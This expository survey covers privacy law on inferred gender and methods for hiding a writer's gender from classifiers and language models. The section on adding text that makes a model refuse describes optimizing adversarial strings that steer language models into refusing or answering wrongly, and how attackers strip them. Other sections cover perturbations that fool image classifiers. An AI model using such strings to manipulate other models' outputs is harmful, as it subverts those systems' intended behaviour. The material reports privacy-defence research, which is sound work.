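Privacy rules for American companies come mostly from the states. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that people who ask a business for their data are also entitled to its internal inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. Since 2023 the Act has exempted more public information, including what people publish about themselves, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a guess about someone's gender based on their public posts. The exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

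California's list of sensitive information, like the GDPR's, omits gender. Oregon, Delaware, New Jersey, Maryland and, since July 2026, Connecticut list transgender or non-binary status as sensitive. Most of these states require consent before a company processes such data, but Maryland allows processing only where strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, and bans selling the data. These laws generally exempt public information.

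Where the law lists non-binary status, but not gender, as sensitive data, a classifier that can answer "non-binary" produces sensitive data. A cruder one that forces everyone into "male" or "female" mostly doesn't, so it oddly faces lighter rules.

Illinois has the strictest rule for faces. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law covers only face measurements that can identify someone. A company whose classifier measures a face, returns "female" and keeps nothing else could probably use that defence.

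India's law is more permissive about public posts than the EU's. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and it gives the example of a woman who publishes personal data on social media while blogging her views. It is unclear whether the exemption also covers her gender if she never stated it and a company inferred it.

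### Regulating the guess or its use

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case for regulating inferences in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law gives people much better control over the data that go into a system than over what comes out. For example, the CJEU held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data. The later *Nowak* ruling widened the definition of personal data, but Wachter and Mittelstadt doubted that the right to correct data would do much against a prediction that nobody can check.

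"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that companies should have to justify "high-risk" inferences in advance. These are inferences that are invasive or damaging to reputation, hard to verify, and used in important decisions. The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

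This proposal is a poor fit for gender, because a user can usually confirm or correct the inference in one word and choosing which razor advert to show is not an important decision. The accuracy test also gets easier to pass as models improve, yet it is a correct guess that reveals the gender of a woman who chose a neutral username. Only the questions about acceptable data and relevance would protect her. The CJEU asked SNCF similar questions in *Mousse*, which suggests that existing law can provide some of this protection.

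Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues for the other approach in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He says that once software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, nearly all data become sensitive, and a list of special categories no longer distinguishes sensitive data from the rest. He thinks the law should focus instead on use, harm and risk. The Lithuanian ruling supports his premise, since it treated a spouse's name as protected data. The job-advert decisions against Meta and *Tickle v Giggle* also support his argument, because their outcomes depended on unequal treatment, not on how anyone had worked out the users' gender.

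The disagreement is over whether an inference does harm before anyone acts on it. Solove's approach leaves harmless counting alone, which matters to auditors who have to infer gender to detect discrimination. But it depends on someone noticing how the inference was used. A woman whom a harasser has singled out on a forum by her inferred gender sees only the messages, and a job seeker does not see the advert that was shown to men. A rule on the inference itself can apply earlier, while the list of names is still on the company's server, though in the United States it would also face a constitutional objection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down on free-speech grounds a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records and their use in marketing. A state that banned companies from drawing conclusions from public posts would have to show why *Sorrell* does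 not apply.

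## Hiding gender from classifiers

Users who want to hide their gender can delete whatever gives it away, reword it, or add something that misleads the classifier. At best, the classifier then does no better than it would without seeing the account, which means 50% accuracy in a group with equal numbers of men and women. Pushing accuracy far below 50% does not protect users better, because if a classifier is wrong about 90% of disguised users, anyone who knows about the disguise can reverse its answers and be right about 90% of them.

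### Names and profile details

The obvious first step in hiding gender is to remove the full name. This lowered the accuracy of the classifier built by Burger and colleagues from 92.0% to 84.3%. With only the tweets left, the classifier was still 75.5% accurate.

Removing a name also hides it only from people who have not already collected it. Burger's team had been sampling Twitter since April 2009, and they kept every version of each user's name, screen name and description and gave them all to the classifier. A new account under a neutral name is therefore safer than an old account with a new name, and it also starts with no posts.

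### Swapping words

Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, tried to hide a writer's gender by changing the wording of posts. They begin with a tweet they rewrote by hand. Most classifiers would attribute "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" to a woman because of the "omg", the stretched word and the exclamation marks. The rewrite, "Dude I'm so stoked", has the same message but looks male. Their program makes similar changes automatically, one word at a time.

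Suppose a woman writes "Took my friend here" in a restaurant review and wants to pass as a man. The program first measures how strongly each word *w* is associated with men rather than women:

$$\mathrm{Assoc}(w) = \mathrm{nPMI}(w, M) - \mathrm{nPMI}(w, F), \qquad \mathrm{nPMI}(w, g) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(w,g)}{P(w)\,P(g)}}{-\ln P(w,g)}.$$

The second formula gives a positive value if people of gender *g* use the word more than one would expect by chance. The program keeps words with a positive value. For a word with a negative value, such as "friend", it lists words with similar embeddings that men use more, then picks the one that best fits both the old word and the two words on either side of it. This produces "Took my buddy here", which the classifier labelled male.

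A threshold sets how similar a replacement must be. The table shows how often the classifier still identified the true gender when every test user tried to pass as the other gender.

| Similarity threshold | Words changed, Twitter | Accuracy, Twitter | Words changed, Yelp | Accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0% | 69.7% | 0% | 74.7% |
| 0.9 (strict) | 2.6% | 62.1% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
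| 0.8 | 5.9% | 48.4% | 4.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.5 (loose) | 15.2% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

On Twitter, changing about one word in 17 reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. In the first step on Yelp, replacing about one word in 160 reversed the predictions of a classifier that had been right three times out of four. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, and the paper doesn't explain it.

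Reddy and Knight judged that the program often preserved the meaning, but they used no outside readers. It changed "burgers" to "paninis" and "Lafayette" to "Plano". It also changed a man's "My wife and I can't wait to go back" to "My husband and I", which they rated as somewhat similar in meaning, although it makes a true statement false. They excluded reviews of businesses with a strongly male or female clientele, arguing that nobody can disguise a review about a pedicure without changing its message. Real users write about such things, so the program would probably do worse on the full range of their posts.

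### Fooling an unfamiliar classifier

Reddy and Knight's program learned from the same collection of users as the classifier, and it targeted the feature that the classifier used, single words. Real users don't know what software will analyze their posts. *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała, 2021) tested how much this matters.

In their method, the user trains a simple classifier as a stand-in for the unknown one. The program deletes each word in turn to find which ones the stand-in depends on most. It then replaces those words with synonyms or with words that BERT predicts for the gap, until the stand-in's prediction changes. The researchers tested the altered text on a different classifier, the n-gram SVM that won PAN 2017, which had correctly identified gender for 94.0% of the unaltered blocks of up to 100 tweets. The table shows its accuracy after BERT's replacements.

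| Training data for the stand-in | Any replacement allowed | Only replacements that pass a meaning check |
|---|---|---|
| Same data as the real classifier | 8.5% | 72.5% |
| Tweets by users who stated their gender | 42.0% | 89.0% |
| Tweets from hate-speech research | 79.0% | 88.0% |

The second row is the realistic case, since anyone could collect such tweets by keyword search in less than a day. The disguise transferred well only when the replacements didn't have to preserve meaning. When a check required each replacement to be the same part of speech and the whole text to stay similar, the classifier's score fell by only five points.

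Replacements that change the meaning can still look natural. The program changed the end of one tweet from "i need another job asap" to "i need another guy man", and every rater who saw it thought it was unaltered. When the program used the stand-in from the second row, raters spotted about 62% of the texts altered with BERT and 95% of those altered with synonyms.

Emmery and colleagues altered only 200 blocks of tweets. These came from the end of a collection that averages about 13 blocks per person, so they may represent fewer than 20 people. All the classifiers also relied on counts of words or letters, and a language model can draw conclusions that such counts miss.

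### Rewriting with a language model

Staab, Vero and colleagues, who tested attribute inference on Reddit in 2023, have also used language models for defence. Their *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) describes a system in which one model guesses the writer's attributes from a text and explains its reasons, and a second rewrites the passages that revealed them. The models repeat these steps until the first has nothing left to guess or they reach a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the first rewrite removed direct references to the author's sex, and the guesser then relied on subtler features of the language. After a second rewrite, it could no longer infer the sex with certainty.

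The researchers tested this loop on 426 Reddit profiles with eight attributes each. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked names, places and similar details, and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop. Fifty people compared rewrites from the first three rounds with the Azure versions and rated the rewrites more readable (0.89 against 0.38 on a scale up to 1) and closer to the original meaning (0.73 against 0.47). The loop still loses some meaning, since that rating fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

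Gender is harder to hide than those averages suggest. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could name the right city in only 1.3% of cases, but a blind guess at gender is right about half the time. A text's topic can also reveal gender. When someone wrote about which shade of lipstick they liked, the rewriter removed every mention of the author's sex, but the guesser still correctly answered "female". Staab and colleagues are unsure whether such a text counts as anonymous, but if the guess is the same, the user's gender is no better hidden than before.

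Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, do report a figure for gender alone. They extended the loop by giving the rewriter a list of the words that most influence a model and a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind the guess. Their instructions allow "my husband and I" to become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I", which rules out the kind of false statement Reddy and Knight's program produced. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, guessed gender correctly for 79% of the original texts and 53% of the rewritten ones, which is close to chance.

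Rewriting a post to hide its author's gender can remove most of its content. In one case, a man had written about his teenage love of James Bond and called himself "a bloke in Montreal". The rewrite replaced Bond with "famous movies" and the man's description of himself with "a person in a city", and the model's guess changed from male to female.

### Anonymising text on the user's own device

Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Look Twice before You Leap* that this defence requires users to send their original text to a company that runs a language model, the kind of system they are trying to hide from. Users can avoid this by running a small model on their own computers, but Duan and colleagues found that small models edit far too much. They treat harmless details as clues, remove them, and eventually reduce a lively story to a bland summary. Duan and colleagues therefore add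 a third role between the guesser and the rewriter, which checks whether each supposed clue is real and stops the loop when none is. This works because small models are better at checking a claim than at producing a correct one.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to rewrite text, rewarding it for hiding the writer's attributes while keeping the meaning. The model runs on the user's device at about 1% of the cost of the GPT-4o system it learned from.

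Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh first rewarded their rewriting model when the guesser was wrong. The model learned to keep the revealing detail and reword it just enough to mislead that particular guesser, but a stronger model could still guess correctly. They then penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, which forced the rewriting model to delete the detail. They also had to limit how much it could shorten a text, because a nearly empty post reveals nothing and earned a high privacy score.

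### Adding text that makes a model refuse

Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the post unchanged and adding a string of text to make a model decline to guess. A program starts with a draft string and randomly replaces a few pieces of it, keeping a change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with "I", and later to continue with "cannot" or "apologize". This can take up to 10,000 tries. Because the method requires access to the model's probabilities, the researchers used it only on open models.

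With such a string added, Llama 2 guessed no one's gender correctly, but this 0% accuracy counts every refusal as a wrong answer. An attacker who tossed a coin after each refusal would be right half the time, close to the 53% accuracy after rewriting, so the two defences leave roughly the same uncertainty about any one person. The practical advantage of refusal is that someone trying to compile a list of women can't get one from that model.

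This protection is also fragile. The strings cut a small Llama 2 model's accuracy across all eight attributes from 54% to 2%, but accuracy rose back to 27% when the attacker first deleted a few characters from the end of each post. Having GPT-4o remove odd-looking text before the guess raised a newer Llama model's accuracy from 0% to 34%. Some models, such as Qwen2.5, tend to guess anyway, so the researchers tuned the string for those models to produce a wrong answer. A string assembled from random pieces would presumably also confuse the account's followers.

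### What people manage on their own

Most people won't run any of this software, so it matters how well they can spot and remove clues themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short invented posts, each of which allowed a model to infer one attribute. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. When a post revealed sex, between 42% and 50% recognised this, compared with the 40% expected from random answers.

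The researchers then told participants which attribute the post revealed and asked them to rewrite the post. Only 28% of the rewrites blocked the guess. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple request, blocked it in 50% of its rewrites. A tool that replaces personal details with placeholders blocked it in 24% of the posts where it found such details.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
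|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The researchers selected the 124 rewrites behind these figures to include about as many successes as failures, so the success rates are too high for ordinary attempts. The ranking is still useful, and it puts rewording, the most popular strategy, last. For example, someone trying to hide a taxi driver's job changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which kept the clue. The participants were also editing someone else's text and knew which attribute to hide, while people checking their own posts usually have no such hint.

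Rewording alone also did little in other tests. Staab's team tried a dedicated paraphrasing program, which barely reduced GPT-4's accuracy and damaged the text. In *I Am No One* (2026), which is about hiding an author's identity rather than gender, plain paraphrasing lowered the F1 score for identifying the author from 66 to 53, while rewriting guided by a profile of the author's style lowered it to 26. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a simple request to a language model hid some authors well and others badly.

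### Pictures

Tiny changes can mislead an image classifier because a picture contains so many numbers. Take a linear classifier that gives a weight $w_i$ to each of the 150,528 brightness values in a 224 by 224 colour picture. Raising a value slightly where the weight is negative and lowering it where the weight is positive, by the same amount ε each time, reduces the score by

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

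If the weights average 0.0001 in size and ε is one brightness step out of 255, the score falls by about 15. A 95% probability of "female" corresponds to a score of only 2.9, so the label flips, and nobody looking at the picture would notice the change. These numbers are invented, but similar changes also work on real networks, which are not linear. Reddy and Knight mention research in which invisible distortions made a neural network label a truck as an ostrich.

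Vahid Mirjalili and Arun Ross of Michigan State University applied the idea to faces in 2017. Their method alters a photograph until a gender classifier mislabels it, while keeping the person recognisable to face-matching software. This could suit an organisation that needs photographs to verify identity but doesn't need to know anyone's gender. It protects social media users less, because visitors to their profiles still see the same face.

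The method predates vision-language models, and a picture altered to mislead a 2017 classifier may not mislead a current one. In Emmery's results, text altered to mislead one classifier was much less effective against another. Resizing and compression during upload may also erase changes this small.

Users themselves try cruder methods. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about AI models that analyse their videos. Thirteen believed that such models could infer basic details such as age and gender. Participants described blurring or pixelating parts of their footage but doubted that this worked against advanced AI. Their doubt is reasonable, because blurring a face leaves the rest of the scene visible. One participant thought that a video of a cat could be enough for a model to guess "young female". A model may also default to "male"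 when it can't see a face, in which case blurring would hide the gender of many women but not of many men.

### What platforms and model makers can do

Platforms can make it harder to collect posts in bulk. In 2009 Burger's team could collect about 400,000 tweets a day through Twitter's official data feed, around 2% of all tweets, and it eventually had 213 million. Restrictions on such feeds now make it expensive to classify a whole platform. They do little to protect a person whom someone has already singled out, because a model with web browsing can find that person's profile from the handle alone. They also shut out researchers who audit platforms for discrimination.

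Companies that make models can train them to refuse to infer gender, but existing models refuse very unevenly, and someone refused by one model can try another.

A company that uses posts for some other purpose, such as recommending jobs, could try to remove gender from its system's internal representation, the list of numbers that the system computes for each text. The usual method is adversarial training. An encoder *E* turns text into numbers, a task network *T* uses them for the company's purpose, and an adversary *A* tries to predict gender from them. Training solves

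$$\min_{E,\,T}\; \max_{A}\; \bigl(L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{gender}}\bigr),$$

where each *L* measures how badly a network does its job and λ sets how much hiding gender matters. The adversary tries to make $L_{\text{gender}}$ small, and the encoder tries to make it large without harming the task.

Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested adversarial training on tweets in 2018. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to chance, which suggested that the demographic information was gone. But a new classifier trained on the finished representations did substantially better than chance, and Elazar and Goldberg warned against relying on the technique. A job recommender trained this way could still treat men and women differently even if its developer's test detected no gender information.
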